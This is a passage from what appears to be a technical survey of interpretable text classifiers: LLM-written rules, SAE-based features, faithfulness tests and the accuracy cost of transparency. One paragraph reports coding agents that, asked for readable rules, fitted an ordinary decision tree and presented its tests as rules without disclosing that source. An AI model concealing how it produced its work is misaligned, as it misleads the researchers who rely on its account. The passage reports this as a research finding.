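| 250 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 23.9 |
| 600 | 22.8 | 22.4 | 24.1 |
| 1,200 | 22.4 | 22.0 | 24.8 |
| 2,000 | 22.2 | 21.3 | 24.2 |

CLIPPER led when data were scarce, but classical search overtook it as the number of examples grew. This is expected if the language model supplies background knowledge, which is less necessary when the dataset is large enough. Another version of CLIPPER also received the best single condition for each column, as found by SLIPPER's search. It beat SLIPPER at every training size except one of the nine, 2,000 examples, where its error was 21.6% and SLIPPER's was 21.3%.

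The comparison with SLIPPER also leaves out some strong competitors. On eight datasets with 250 examples, RuleFit, which combines up to 30 rules with a linear model, had an error of 22.2%, and a sum of 15 one-question trees had an error of 22.4%. The version of CLIPPER with the list of conditions had an error of 22.5%, so on tabular data CLIPPER roughly matches the best older methods that add up simple tests.

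The outer procedure mattered more than the choice of language model. Six models, including one with only 9 billion parameters, gave errors within 1.5 points of each other, while the one-shot classifier was 2.4 points worse than CLIPPER at 1,200 examples. With the language model, a simpler procedure that removes the examples each rule matches and asks for another rule did about as well as boosting, the reweighting scheme. This was not true with discrete search.

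### Scrambling the names

Kumar and colleagues tested whether background knowledge explains CLIPPER's results by replacing the names of the datasets, columns, categories and classes with meaningless codes, so that a column such as "education" might become "a05". They kept the numbers, missing values, row order and training-test split the same. SLIPPER uses only the values, so it would do equally well either way. Any systematic harm to CLIPPER must therefore come from the language model losing the information in the names.

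With 250 examples, scrambling raised CLIPPER's average error on eight datasets from 22.7% to 23.8%. SLIPPER's error with the same number of examples was 23.1%, so CLIPPER was slightly more accurate than SLIPPER before scrambling and slightly less accurate after it. Error rose by 3.3 points on predicting whether water is safe to drink and by 2.7 on predicting which telephone customers will leave, but hardly changed on loan repayment. It fell by 2.2 points on predicting which students go to college, though that estimate is uncertain. If the fall is real, it may be because the names had led to plausible rules that didn't fit the data.

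The test measures how much the names help, but a name can help in two ways. "Education" may prompt the model to use the fact that graduates tend to earn more, which is useful for any dataset about income. It may also trigger recall of a public dataset that was in the training data, along with published analyses of it. Scrambling the names removes both kinds of help, so the test can't separate them. A model that has memorised which rules work on a benchmark would do worse on new data than on the benchmark.

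The text datasets raise the same concern, because they have been public for years. Kumar and colleagues therefore added a collection of economics abstracts, where the task is to identify papers that use machine learning. The labels appeared in February 2025, after the language model's training data ended, although the abstracts are older.

| Training abstracts | CLIPPER, raw text | CLIPPER, words only | SLIPPER, words only |
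|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 17.7 |
| 200 | 8.5 | 9.7 | 10.9 |
| 750 | 6.9 | 9.0 | 8.4 |

CLIPPER's advantage with 50 abstracts can't come from memorised labels. The language model seems to need few examples because it already knows the vocabulary of machine learning, as a person familiar with the field would. But with 750 abstracts and only words to work with, SLIPPER was slightly better. CLIPPER's remaining advantage on raw text may come from its ability to write more flexible patterns rather than from knowing the vocabulary. This is only one dataset, and its vocabulary is unusually easy, so the result doesn't show how much of the ten-point lead on the older datasets would remain on new ones.

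### Rules that sometimes give no answer

CLIPPER always returns a label because it has a default score. The system in *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) gives no answer when none of its rules match. A language model writes the initial rules, which are text patterns, from labelled examples. The system tests them on separate development data, groups the mistakes by type and sends a sample of mistakes from the training data back to the model, which proposes repairs. The system accepts a repair only if precision on the development data improves or the overall score doesn't fall.

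When two rules disagree, RuleChef applies the one with the higher assigned priority and breaks ties by precision. It estimates precision as the lower end of a confidence interval, because two correct predictions out of two are little evidence that a rule is reliable. At the usual 95% level, the lower end is 0.34 for two out of two and 0.89 for 95 out of 100.

RuleChef's rules sorted customer questions to a bank into five topics. They assigned a topic to 62.5% of the 200 test questions and were right on 97.6% of those, so they classified 61.0% of all the questions correctly. A language model prompted directly got 98.0% right, and a logistic regression on sentence embeddings got 95.0%. The rules could handle the easy questions and pass the rest to a larger model, but they leave too many questions unanswered to replace it.

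Kumar and colleagues ran CLIPPER and RuleChef on the same questions with the same language model. CLIPPER had the lower error in all 50 runs, by about 28 to 30 percentage points on average, and its error was 8.0% with 200 training questions. They gave each question that RuleChef left unanswered the most common topic in the training data. This penalises a system designed to give no answer when unsure, but RuleChef answered only about half of the questions. After the first repairs, it usually replaced its initial rules with one broad pattern per topic.

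In a second experiment, the language model wrote patterns to find personal information in decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. The patterns worked better for items with a fixed format, such as dates and case numbers, than for items defined by meaning, such as names and places. A single request to the model gave an F1 of 74.2 for fixed-format items and 7.4 for the others. Repairing mistakes without checking the repairs on development data raised the second score to 38.2 but lowered the first to 63.2, because the model wrote patterns that fitted only the mistakes it had been shown. Adding the check raised the scores to 83.5 for fixed-format items and 44.4 for the others.

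Readable rules are also easy to repair. One rule for quantities kept matching case numbers such as "1432/03". After Kovács and colleagues wrote one sentence telling the model not to match that format, the F1 for quantities rose from 5.7 to 35.6. The score for demographic details, which they hadn't tried to change, fell by 2.7 points, but scores vary by about three points between repeated runs. Most of their results come from single runs, so only the larger differences are informative.

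RuleChef can also copy another model by training on its answers instead of human labels. After learning from 50 answers from a language model, it had 40 rules that covered about half of the bank questions with a precision of 96.0%.

### Text patterns from SAE features

A regular expression is a pattern that a computer can search for in text, such as a run of digits or a capitalised word. *Routing Without Embeddings* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoder (SAE) features to decide which regular expressions to write for routing, which means choosing the language model most likely to answer a question well.

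The RegexRoute method starts with 16,384 SAE features and sorts them into 128 families that tend to be active on the same documents. Claude Opus 5 receives descriptions of each family's features, along with typical tokens, and writes candidate patterns. Claude may not use ordinary content words, so the patterns have to rely on punctuation, capital letters, layout or code keywords. A program counts each pattern's matches in thousands of documents and checks whether the documents with the most matches are also those where the family is most active. Claude revises its patterns based on these scores, and the program keeps the best one for each family. After that, the inputs can be computed without the SAE or any language model.

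Agreement is measured with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings agree on every pair of documents and 0 if they agree as often as they disagree. On new documents, the patterns averaged 0.47, so a pattern and its family agreed on about 74% of pairs, ignoring ties. The patterns are thus rough substitutes for the features, but readers can tell what a pattern measures, such as the number of digits, without relying on its name.

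Across four benchmarks, routing with the 128 patterns averaged 76.43% accuracy, compared with 76.41% for the best embedding. Always choosing the best single model gave 73.50%, so there was little room for methods to differ. Patterns that Claude wrote without information from the SAE reached 75.67%, so the SAE improved accuracy somewhat.

The router that reached 76.43% has readable inputs but is hard to read itself, because it averages the predictions of 100 to 300 large trees. A single tree with at most 128 leaves reached 75.17%, more than a single tree reached on any of the embeddings. However, its improvement over always choosing the best single model was more than two fifths smaller than the full router's.

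The list of patterns also contains duplicates. Five of the 128 count words that start with a capital letter followed by lower-case letters, and three count digits. A ranking of inputs by importance could therefore place capital letters too low, as it does with near-identical yes/no questions.

It is also unclear why such superficial patterns work. Lu and colleagues found that pairs of questions the router treats alike come from the same source dataset 68% of the time, compared with 18% for random pairs. They had removed each benchmark's standard instructions so that the router couldn't identify a source by its template. But formatting may still reveal the source, and the router may have learned which model does best on each one. In that case, a count of capital letters, like the weight on "Spielberg", would work as long as new questions come from the same mixture of sources. The router kept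 most of its accuracy when a language model reworded the questions, averaging 75.62%, but the reworded questions still came from the same sources.

### Finding combinations of columns

There are too many possible combinations of inputs to give each one its own term in an additive model. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a large pretrained model to choose among them. The teacher, TabPFN, is a neural network for tables, not a language model. Its developers trained the original version entirely on synthetic tables, so it learned how columns can combine but not facts about subjects such as cars or medicine.

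The method first gives TabPFN the training data. For each example, it hides different sets of columns, records how the prediction changes and identifies the combinations that matter most. The combinations that come up most often across all examples become extra terms in the additive model:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y\mid x])=\beta+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{I} f_I(x_I)$$

Here $g$ converts the expected outcome to the scale on which contributions add up, each $f_j$ is a curve for one column, and each $f_I$ is a function of a chosen combination $I$ of two or three columns. The researchers fit these functions to the real labels, and the finished model runs without TabPFN.

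They tested the method on 79 small datasets and ranked nine ways of choosing combinations, seven of which were versions of their own method. With one combination allowed, the main version had an average rank of 1.82 for regression error, compared with 3.56 for FAST, the standard method, which considers only pairs. With eight combinations, the ranks were 4.23 and 4.91. The teacher therefore helps most when the model must stay small, which is also when it is easiest to read. But average ranks don't show how large the improvements were, and on one classification measure FAST ranked slightly better at some sizes.

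In a dataset of used Fiat 500 cars, the method found that price depends jointly on longitude, latitude and whether the car is a sport model. Readers can see this effect on two maps, one for sport models and one for other cars, but the maps don't show why location affects the price of one type more than the other. Jia and colleagues warn that the additive model can also learn false combinations of features from the teacher.

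### What a rule leaves unexplained

A CLIPPER rule shows exactly what it contributes to a prediction. The person in the census data matches the income rule because they are married, over 30, educated and in full-time work, and the rule adds 1.04 to their score. This doesn't mean that getting married would raise a person's income. The rule also doesn't show why the language model included marriage, which may have come from general knowledge, a pattern in the 100 examples or memory of this much-studied dataset.

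The model's comments are unreliable. Its comment above the income rule mentions education, marriage and working hours but omits age, which the code also tests. The record of its queries is more useful because it shows that the model added the age condition after checking that the condition removed some errors. However, the record begins only after the model had chosen which conditions to try.

Rules supplied by a coding agent may come from a conventional learning algorithm rather than from the language model itself. Kumar and colleagues gave the whole task to general-purpose coding agents and asked for a short list of readable rules. In 10 of 24 runs, an agent using OpenAI's Sol model downloaded standard machine-learning software. In one of these runs, it fitted an ordinary decision tree and copied the tree's tests into its answer as if/then rules. The rules were accurate, met every stated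 requirement and were as readable as any others, but a reader could not tell from their wording that they came from a decision tree. When the researchers repeated the runs and explicitly banned existing learning algorithms, Sol's average error on seven datasets rose from 20.7% to 22.9%.

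## Testing whether the explanation is faithful

People can read a predictor correctly and still get a false account of why it made a prediction. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines an explanation as plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately describes how the model made its prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other. The paper also warns that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it, so a short weighted sum needs the same tests as any other explanation.

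Take a student that uses SAE features and labels the Spielberg review negative because the review "complains about length". This explanation is a chain with four links:

| Link | What has to be true | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | The feature lowered the student's score by the stated amount | Recompute the score |
| Label | The feature is active when a review complains about length | Compare the label with texts, including texts on which the feature is silent |
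| Teacher | The language model gives the same verdict for the same reason | Compare the two models' outputs, including on edited texts |
| Cause | The film's length really contributed to the writer's verdict | Compare otherwise similar cases, or run an experiment |

Someone who uses the student in place of the teacher doesn't need the teacher link, and someone who only wants to know how the student works doesn't need the cause link either.

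### Recomputing the score

In a phrase table, a short regression or a set of weighted rules, each feature's contribution can be calculated exactly. For example, a feature with a weight of −1.2 and an activation of 0.9 contributes −1.08.

LIME and SHAP explain a black box after training, and their arithmetic is only approximate. LIME makes altered copies of a text, records the black box's output for each and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which average each word's effect on the score over all the orders in which the words can be added. Suppose a black box scores "good" at +2, "not good" at −2, and both "not" alone and an empty text at 0. "Good" changes the score by +2 if it is added first and by −2 if it is added after "not", so its average is 0. "Not" changes the score by 0 if it is added first and by −4 if it is added second, so its average is −2.

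These values add up to the correct total of −2, but they don't show what happens when a word is removed. A reader would expect deleting "not" to raise the score to 0, when it would actually raise it to +2. The reader would also expect deleting "good" to change nothing, when it would raise the score from −2 to 0. A linear fit in the style of LIME, with all four versions weighted equally, gives the words the same values and an intercept of 1, and its prediction is wrong by 1 for every version. LIME normally gives more weight to versions close to the original, which changes the errors, but a linear model still can't represent the interaction between the words.

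Sampling adds further error. Even a 20-word text has more than a million possible subsets of words, so both methods usually try only some of them, and repeated runs can give different explanations.

### Checking labels against texts

A feature's precision is the share of the texts activating it that really contain the labelled concept. Its sensitivity is the share of texts containing the concept that activate it, and its specificity is the share of texts without the concept on which it stays silent. (Movva and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of the feature, so in their guarantee "precision" means what this section calls sensitivity, and "recall" means precision.)

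Suppose 10% of reviews complain about length, and the feature has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. Out of 1,000 reviews, it is active on 80 of the 100 that complain and on 45 of the 900 that don't. The label is therefore right for 80 of the 125 reviews that activate the feature, or 64%. For a concept present in a share $\pi$ of texts,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi+(1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)}$$

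If only 1% of reviews complained about length, the precision would be 14%. If 10% did, reaching 95% precision would require a specificity of about 99.5%. Explanations usually cite several features, which makes an error more likely. If three features each have a precision of 64% and their errors are independent, all three labels are right only 26% of the time.

The choice of test texts can hide this problem. If half the test reviews complained about length, the same feature would have a precision of 94%. Movva and colleagues chose their labels using only texts on which the feature was strongly or weakly active, so their score doesn't measure whether the concept occurs in texts where the feature is inactive. They also tried a score that included random texts, and the labels chosen with it predicted the outcomes about equally well.

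Sensitivity is hard to measure because the texts that a feature misses are scattered among all those that don't activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) therefore show a language model 15 excerpts that activate a feature, ask it to write ten similar ones, and count how many of the new texts activate the feature. They don't give the language model the feature's label. In early trials, including a label made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

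They applied this to an SAE with about a million features, trained on the small model Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. To check that the new texts weren't bad imitations, annotators compared them with real examples without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves.

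Only about 6% of these features had such low sensitivity, but the selection was favourable because Tian and colleagues left out features that were rare or that depended on more context than a short excerpt provides. This removed 79% of the features in the largest SAEs. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. A larger SAE may offer more specific concepts, but its features miss more of the texts they should detect.

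The test measures sensitivity to texts like the feature's own examples, which may cover a narrower range than its label describes. The "living room" feature that did not respond to French would probably pass, because its examples would be in English and so would the new texts.

A bad label can result from a flaw in the feature or from a mistake by the language model that wrote the label. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps researchers tell which. Three language models label each feature independently, three automatic scores rate the labels, and a person inspects selected cases. If a feature is active on texts with nothing in common, or if two features divide mathematical terms between them arbitrarily, the SAE is at fault and a new label won't help. If the active texts share a word ending or a topic that the labels omit, the labels need to be rewritten. The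 tool treats agreement between the three labels as a sign of reliability, although Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the language models may share biases.

### Replacing features with answers to their labels

The substitution test measures how much of a student's accuracy its labels can account for. An annotator, usually a language model, decides whether each label applies to each text, and the researchers replace the features' values with these answers. In the Spielberg review, the activation of 0.9 becomes a 1 if the annotator finds a complaint about length and a 0 otherwise. The result is

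$$\text{loss}=\text{accuracy with feature values}-\text{accuracy with the annotator's answers}$$

A large loss suggests that the features carry information that their labels don't convey. In this test, Movva and colleagues lost 0.06 of R² on Yelp reviews and nothing on congressional speeches. They say the Yelp loss may come from inaccurate labels, annotator mistakes, or the change from graded activations to yes/no answers. Reducing the activations to "active" or "silent" before comparing them with the answers would show how much that change matters.

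Movva and colleagues fitted a new regression to the yes-or-no answers, so their test shows whether the labels predict the outcome but not whether they work with the original student's weights. A stricter test would keep those weights and replace each "yes" with the feature's average activation when it is active.

The choice of label for a feature can make a large difference to how well the answers predict ratings. For one Yelp feature, answers to the best of ten candidate labels, about disputes over billing or refunds, accounted for 10% of the variation in star ratings. Answers to the worst, about the restaurant's attempts to deal with a complaint, accounted for only 0.3%.

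But a wrong label can also pass the test. The label "is disappointed with the restaurant overall" would predict star ratings well even if the feature was active on mentions of parking. Researchers should therefore also compare the answers with the feature's activations on each text, as Peng and colleagues describe.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, ran a much harder substitution test inside a language model, Pythia 160M. They trained a sparse network to imitate one of Pythia's layers, using 32,768 features, of which 32 are active on each token. They then had Llama 3 8B predict every feature's activation from its label and the text, and put these predictions into Pythia. This harmed Pythia's next-token predictions about as much as replacing the sparse network's output with zeros.

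Low specificity explains much of the failure. Even with a specificity of 99%, Llama would wrongly mark more than 300 features as active on each token, about ten times the number that are truly active. The actual average was around 80%, which means roughly 6,500 false activations per token. Paulo and Belrose rescaled the predictions so that each feature was active about as often as it should be, but this removed correct activations along with false ones.

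The result is compatible with the success on congressional speeches. Movva and colleagues needed only yes/no answers for 20 features chosen to predict one outcome, whereas Paulo and Belrose needed the right strength for thousands of features at every token. Labels that are adequate for a short regression can therefore be far too vague to reproduce what a language model computes.

### Comparing the student with its teacher

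A student that is meant to explain its teacher needs high fidelity, which accuracy alone can't establish. Suppose the teacher labels 95 of 100 reviews correctly and the student 90. With two classes, they disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. If the student repeats the teacher's five mistakes and adds five of its own, they agree on 95 reviews. If they never make the same mistake, they disagree on 15 reviews and agree on 85. In general,

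$$\text{agreement}=1-e_T-e_S+2e_{\text{both}}$$

where $e_T$ and $e_S$ are the two error rates and $e_{\text{both}}$ is the share of texts that both get wrong. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 86% of reviews. At 85%, the student makes none of the teacher's mistakes and so can't explain any of them, though these may be the predictions that people most want explained.

Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026), in *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, train a student model, ProtoSurE, to copy a language model's classifications. ProtoSurE splits a text into sentences, embeds each one and compares it with a set of learned vectors called prototypes. The training sentence closest to each prototype serves as its description. In one example, a sentence about a spotless hotel room has a similarity of 0.92 to a prototype about cleanliness, which has a weight of 0.95 for "positive". Multiplying the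 two gives the sentence's contribution of 0.87. Sentences about the staff and the breakfast add 0.70 and 0.45, for a total of 2.02 for "positive" against 0.45 for "negative".

Across four language models and four datasets, ProtoSurE agreed with its teacher 89.6% of the time on average. Agreement was 98.6% for Qwen2.5-7B on hotel reviews but only 70.2% for Llama-3.2-3B on encyclopedia entries. When ProtoSurE disagrees with its teacher, it explains a prediction the teacher didn't make. The variation in agreement supports Jacovi and Goldberg's recommendation to measure faithfulness by degree, for each model and task.

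Two models can also make the same prediction for different reasons, so Wei and colleagues removed sentences and ran the teacher again. Comprehensiveness measures how much the teacher's confidence falls without the sentences that the explanation ranks highest. Sufficiency measures how much it falls when only those sentences remain, so a lower value is better. Wei and colleagues compared ProtoSurE with four attribution methods, including SHAP. Of these, integrated gradients did best on average. It adds up the output's sensitivity to each word along a path from an empty input to the real one.

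On three of the language models, comprehensiveness averaged 0.192 for ProtoSurE and 0.138 for integrated gradients, while sufficiency averaged 0.130 for ProtoSurE and 0.151 for integrated gradients. Removing only the top-ranked sentence changed the teacher's verdict in 16.5% of cases for ProtoSurE and 13.2% for integrated gradients. ProtoSurE's top-ranked sentences were therefore more influential, but most verdicts stayed the same without them, perhaps because reviewers tend to repeat their opinion. On GPT-4o-mini, removing ProtoSurE's top sentences lowered the teacher's confidence by only 0.005, compared with 0.004 for the best alternative.

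ProtoSurE is trained with scores that mark which words influenced the teacher's predictions, which helps somewhat in identifying what those predictions are based on. A reader can follow its final sum by hand, but not the neural encoder that produces the similarity of 0.92.

A student trained only on its teacher's outputs may learn different reasons. DiXtill, a 2024 method from *Xai-driven knowledge distillation of large language models for efficient deployment*, trains a small network to copy both the verdicts and the word scores of a BERT model that classifies tweets about financial markets. The teacher's word scores $\sigma^T$ come from integrated gradients, partly because LIME and SHAP can give inconsistent and unstable explanations. The student's scores $\sigma^S$ come from its attention mechanism, and the training loss includes the term

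$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{XAI}}=\frac12\left(1-\frac{\sigma^T\cdot\sigma^S}{\lVert\sigma^T\rVert\,\lVert\sigma^S\rVert}\right)$$

which is zero when the two sets of scores are proportional. DiXtill's most important words matched the teacher's more closely than those of students trained by ordinary distillation. It was also more accurate, at 84.3% compared with 82.7%, while the teacher reached 85.5%. Copying outputs alone therefore seems to transfer the teacher's reasons incompletely.

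However, DiXtill's training directly rewards scores that match the teacher's, and an attention score doesn't measure how much a word contributed to the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg cite several studies that cast doubt on attention as an explanation. Removing the top-ranked words and running both models again would be a better test of whether the student and teacher depend on the same words.

The SAE-based text detector that Dugan and colleagues built from a fine-tuned model did poorly on the same unfamiliar texts as that model. This suggests that the detector inherited some of the model's misleading cues, but doesn't show which ones.

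Even if the student and teacher made the same prediction on every test example, they might be using different cues. If "Spielberg" and "masterful" always appeared together in the test reviews, the student could rely on one word and the teacher on the other, and their predictions could still match. The difference would show only on texts that contain one word without the other, so fidelity tests should include texts edited to separate such cues.

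### From prediction to cause

Editing documents can also test whether the property named in a feature's label affects the prediction. Dugan and colleagues took 500 human-written and 500 AI-written documents from each of two datasets. For each feature that contributed to a detector's score, they asked a language model to rewrite the document to remove the property named in the feature's label. They then compared the change in the score with the feature's estimated importance.

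On peer reviews, the rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects ranged from 0.69 to 0.81 across versions of the detector, and the two had the same sign for 89% to 99% of features. On general text, the correlation was only 0.36 to 0.62, and the signs matched for 60% to 81% of features, where guessing would give about 50%. Rank correlation measures agreement in the order of the effects, not their size. The rewrites also changed features they were supposed to leave alone, on average by 11% to 88% as much as the target feature.

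A clean edit would show that the property changes the detector's score, but not that it is a genuine mark of AI writing. On the peer reviews, every trained detector had an AUC of about 1.00, and Dugan and colleagues suspect that accidental differences between the human and AI reviews made the task too easy. Testing on reviews from other sources can reveal whether a detector relies on such differences, provided the new reviews don't share them.

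A coefficient can even have the wrong sign as an account of the world. Suppose there are 100 reviews each of epics and comedies:

| Reviews | Mention length: favourable | Don't mention length: favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Epics | 60 of 80 (75%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Comedies | 4 of 20 (20%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| All | 64 of 100 (64%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

In this example, reviews that mention length are less favourable than others within each genre but more favourable overall, because most of them are about epics, which critics like better. A student model without information about genre would learn a positive weight for mentions of length, and its arithmetic, label and fidelity to the teacher could all still be perfect.

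*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) accounts for such background variables when selecting SAE features. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) uses SAE features to represent the background differences, so that people can read what the analysis has adjusted for. Neither approach can correct for unmeasured differences.

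Sometimes the data can't separate two explanations. The Republicans were the majority party when the congressional speeches were given, so no adjustment can show whether "I ask unanimous consent" is typical of Republicans or of the majority party. Speeches from a Congress with a Democratic majority could show which.

Experiments give better evidence of causes. Upworthy randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article, so a reliable difference in clicks is an effect of the headline. But Upworthy didn't randomise which headlines mentioned surprise, and those that did may also have been vaguer or more personal. To measure the effect of surprise, researchers would have to add it to some headlines, change nothing else, and randomly show readers one version or the other.

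### What human ratings measure

Human ratings of an explanation measure its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge faithfulness this way, because they would already need to understand the model, and then they wouldn't need the explanation. Suppose a table of word weights classifies a hostile review as positive because of the weight on "Spielberg". Citing that weight would be a faithful explanation, but it would seem implausible. People would probably give a higher rating to "The reviewer admires the direction", even though the table can't detect admiration.

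An explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the explanations that looked sensible and make better decisions, although the highlighted text had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Unfaithful explanations are more dangerous when they have legal consequences, for example if a judge relies on a convincing but false reason for a prediction that someone will reoffend.

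For the same reason, they advise against scoring explanations by how well they match the reasons people consider correct. A model often makes a wrong prediction for a bad reason, and a faithful explanation should reveal it. The DiXtill paper calls its student's explanations high-quality because, for example, the student highlights "cut", "stock" and "price" in a pessimistic tweet. These words are sensible, but the example doesn't show that they determined the prediction.

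People can still help with tests that have checkable answers. Tian and colleagues' annotators only had to judge whether texts were alike, which requires no knowledge of the model. In another test, called forward simulation, people see a text and its explanation and predict the model's output. Since they can often guess the output from the text alone, a control group should make the same predictions without the explanation. The test should also include texts that the model gets wrong, because common sense helps least with those.

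## Measuring how much accuracy transparency costs

An explanation can pass every test of faithfulness and still describe a predictor that is often wrong. How much accuracy a predictor loses by being readable depends on how readable it has to be, since five weighted features are easier to follow than fifty. It therefore makes sense to measure the trade-off as a curve. Let $\mathcal F_k$ be all the predictors of some type that use at most $k$ features or rules. The curve is

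$$A(k)=\max_{f\in\mathcal F_k}\operatorname{accuracy}(f)$$

where accuracy means accuracy on held-out texts, and the cost of transparency at budget $k$ is the black box's accuracy minus $A(k)$. Suppose film-review predictors reach 84% with five features, 89% with 20 and 91% with 200, while a black box reaches 94%. The cost is then 10, 5 or 3 percentage points, so a single figure means little without the budget.

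The best possible accuracy never falls as the feature budget grows, because a predictor allowed to use 20 features can ignore 15 of them. Measured accuracy sometimes falls because extra features can help a model fit noise in the training data. Researchers also can't try every set of features, so they usually underestimate the best accuracy at a given budget.

*The Price of Interpretability* (2019) notes that for linear models, interpretability often comes down to the number of nonzero weights. But counting weights ignores how complicated each feature is. In *Linearly-interpretable concept embedding models for text analysis* (2025), De Santis, Bich and colleagues prompted the language model Mixtral 8x7B to classify IMDb film reviews directly, and it got 95.05% right. Someone could present Mixtral's answer as the single feature of a transparent predictor, "the reviewer liked the film". A curve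 of accuracy against number of weights would then start at the black box's accuracy, with all the complexity hidden inside that feature. A useful curve therefore also has to fix what computes the features, because a program that counts words is much simpler than a language model that classifies tone.

### What distorts the comparison

Comparing a transparent model with a weak black box understates the accuracy lost to transparency. De Santis and colleagues used a small network trained on Mixtral's embeddings as their main black box, and it scored 86.92% on IMDb. Their transparent model scored 88.44%, so transparency appeared not to reduce accuracy, but both scores were well below the 95.05% from asking Mixtral directly.

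A weak readable model exaggerates how much accuracy transparency loses. On drug reviews, which the paper describes as divided into two classes, a plain linear bottleneck with human-labelled concepts was right only 34.6% of the time. With two classes, reversing every answer would have raised that to 65.4%, above the small network's 63.7%, so a weighted sum of those concepts can do better than the reported figure.

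Transparency also looks cheaper when the embedder has already learned from the labels, as with the fine-tuned BERT behind Singh and colleagues' phrase table.

Memorization of public benchmarks may be a problem for CLIPPER's rules, and it can affect named features too. If a language model has memorized that a crowdfunding project succeeded, it may rate the project's title as clearer than it would otherwise. But memorization can also raise the black box's accuracy, so its effect on the gap between the black box and the named-feature predictor is hard to predict.

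### Breiman and Rudin

In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) gave the classic statement of the conflict between transparency and accuracy, arguing that the most accurate predictors are usually complex. He named the conflict after Occam, the medieval philosopher known for preferring simple explanations. The readable models he considered were mainly linear models and ordinary decision trees, and his examples included medical and genetic data. Breiman still wanted to understand the data, but he proposed extracting that information from the complex model, because it could be more reliable than the coefficients of a simple model that fits badly.

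The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that well-built readable models often lose nothing, and explains this with another of Breiman's observations. Breiman had noticed that many different models often predict the same data about equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If $f^*$ is the best model, the set of nearly equivalent models is

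$$R_\varepsilon=\{f:\operatorname{loss}(f)\le\operatorname{loss}(f^*)+\varepsilon\}$$

If this set contains a simple model, choosing it raises the loss by at most $\varepsilon$. A large set is more likely to contain one, and the set tends to be large when outcomes are noisy. For example, rearrest is hard to predict from past offences, and a complex model can't predict the noise either. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Rudin and colleagues, concludes that simple and accurate models exist for many real-world datasets.

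Breiman's and Rudin's positions conflict less than they seem to. Breiman compared models that people could readily fit in 2001, while Rudin's claim is about the best simple model that exists, which may take a long computer search to find. Rudin's case is also strongest for tables whose columns already have a meaning, such as income in a bank's records. A film review has no such columns, so somebody has to construct readable inputs first, such as a rating of how bored the reviewer was.

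### Tables of data

Recent comparisons on tabular data mostly support Rudin. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets, in 68,500 runs. It found "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and readability, which still allows a black box to be more accurate on some datasets. A systematic review, *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, also found no consistent winner. Neural networks tended to do better with more data and more columns, though their advantage narrowed over time.

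Breiman's view also has some support. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 drug-research tasks in which large collections of decision trees were more accurate than readable models, but only by a limited margin.

Black-box models have also improved since Kruschel and colleagues first posted their results in September 2024. Pretrained networks for tables, such as TabPFN, have become strong competitors, and *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* recommends such networks for some classification tables with few categorical columns. On the 17 regression datasets in *Interpretable AI with Local Distillation*, a single linear model had a median R² 0.11 lower than a method that nearly matched TabPFN. The comparison doesn't include an additive model, which can fit a curve to each column and might have closed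 part of this gap. Billa et al. (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, still describe the comparative evidence on readable models as limited.

### Where the loss arises in text

A transparent text predictor can lose accuracy in two ways. Replacing the text with named features loses information, and combining those features in a simple way may lose more. Researchers can separate the two losses by also fitting a complex model to the named features.

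In De Santis and colleagues' experiment on restaurant reviews, Mixtral answered whether the food, service, ambiance and noise level were good. A weighted sum of the four answers classified 82.71% of the reviews correctly. Boosted trees, a much more complex model, reached 82.70% with the same answers, while the small network trained on embeddings reached 88.80%. The whole loss of about six points therefore came from reducing each review to four answers, rather than from the simplicity of the weighted sum.

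On Italian social-media comments, with four emotions as the concepts, the simple formula did lose some accuracy. The weighted sum reached 77.2%, compared with 79.1% for boosted trees and 84.2% for Mixtral prompted with a few examples. Most of the 7-point gap between the weighted sum and Mixtral still came from the choice of concepts.

### Named features for persuasive arguments

A longer and better list of features should therefore reduce the accuracy lost to transparency. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) tested this in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, using data from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their minds. The task is to pick which of two replies to a post was persuasive.

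To find features, a language model compared pairs drawn from 300 training exchanges and described how they differed. A second step grouped the descriptions into 29 features, such as concrete illustrations and a confrontational tone. A statistical model then estimated each exchange's score on each feature. If $\Delta$ is the difference between two exchanges' scores on feature $k$, the model assumes

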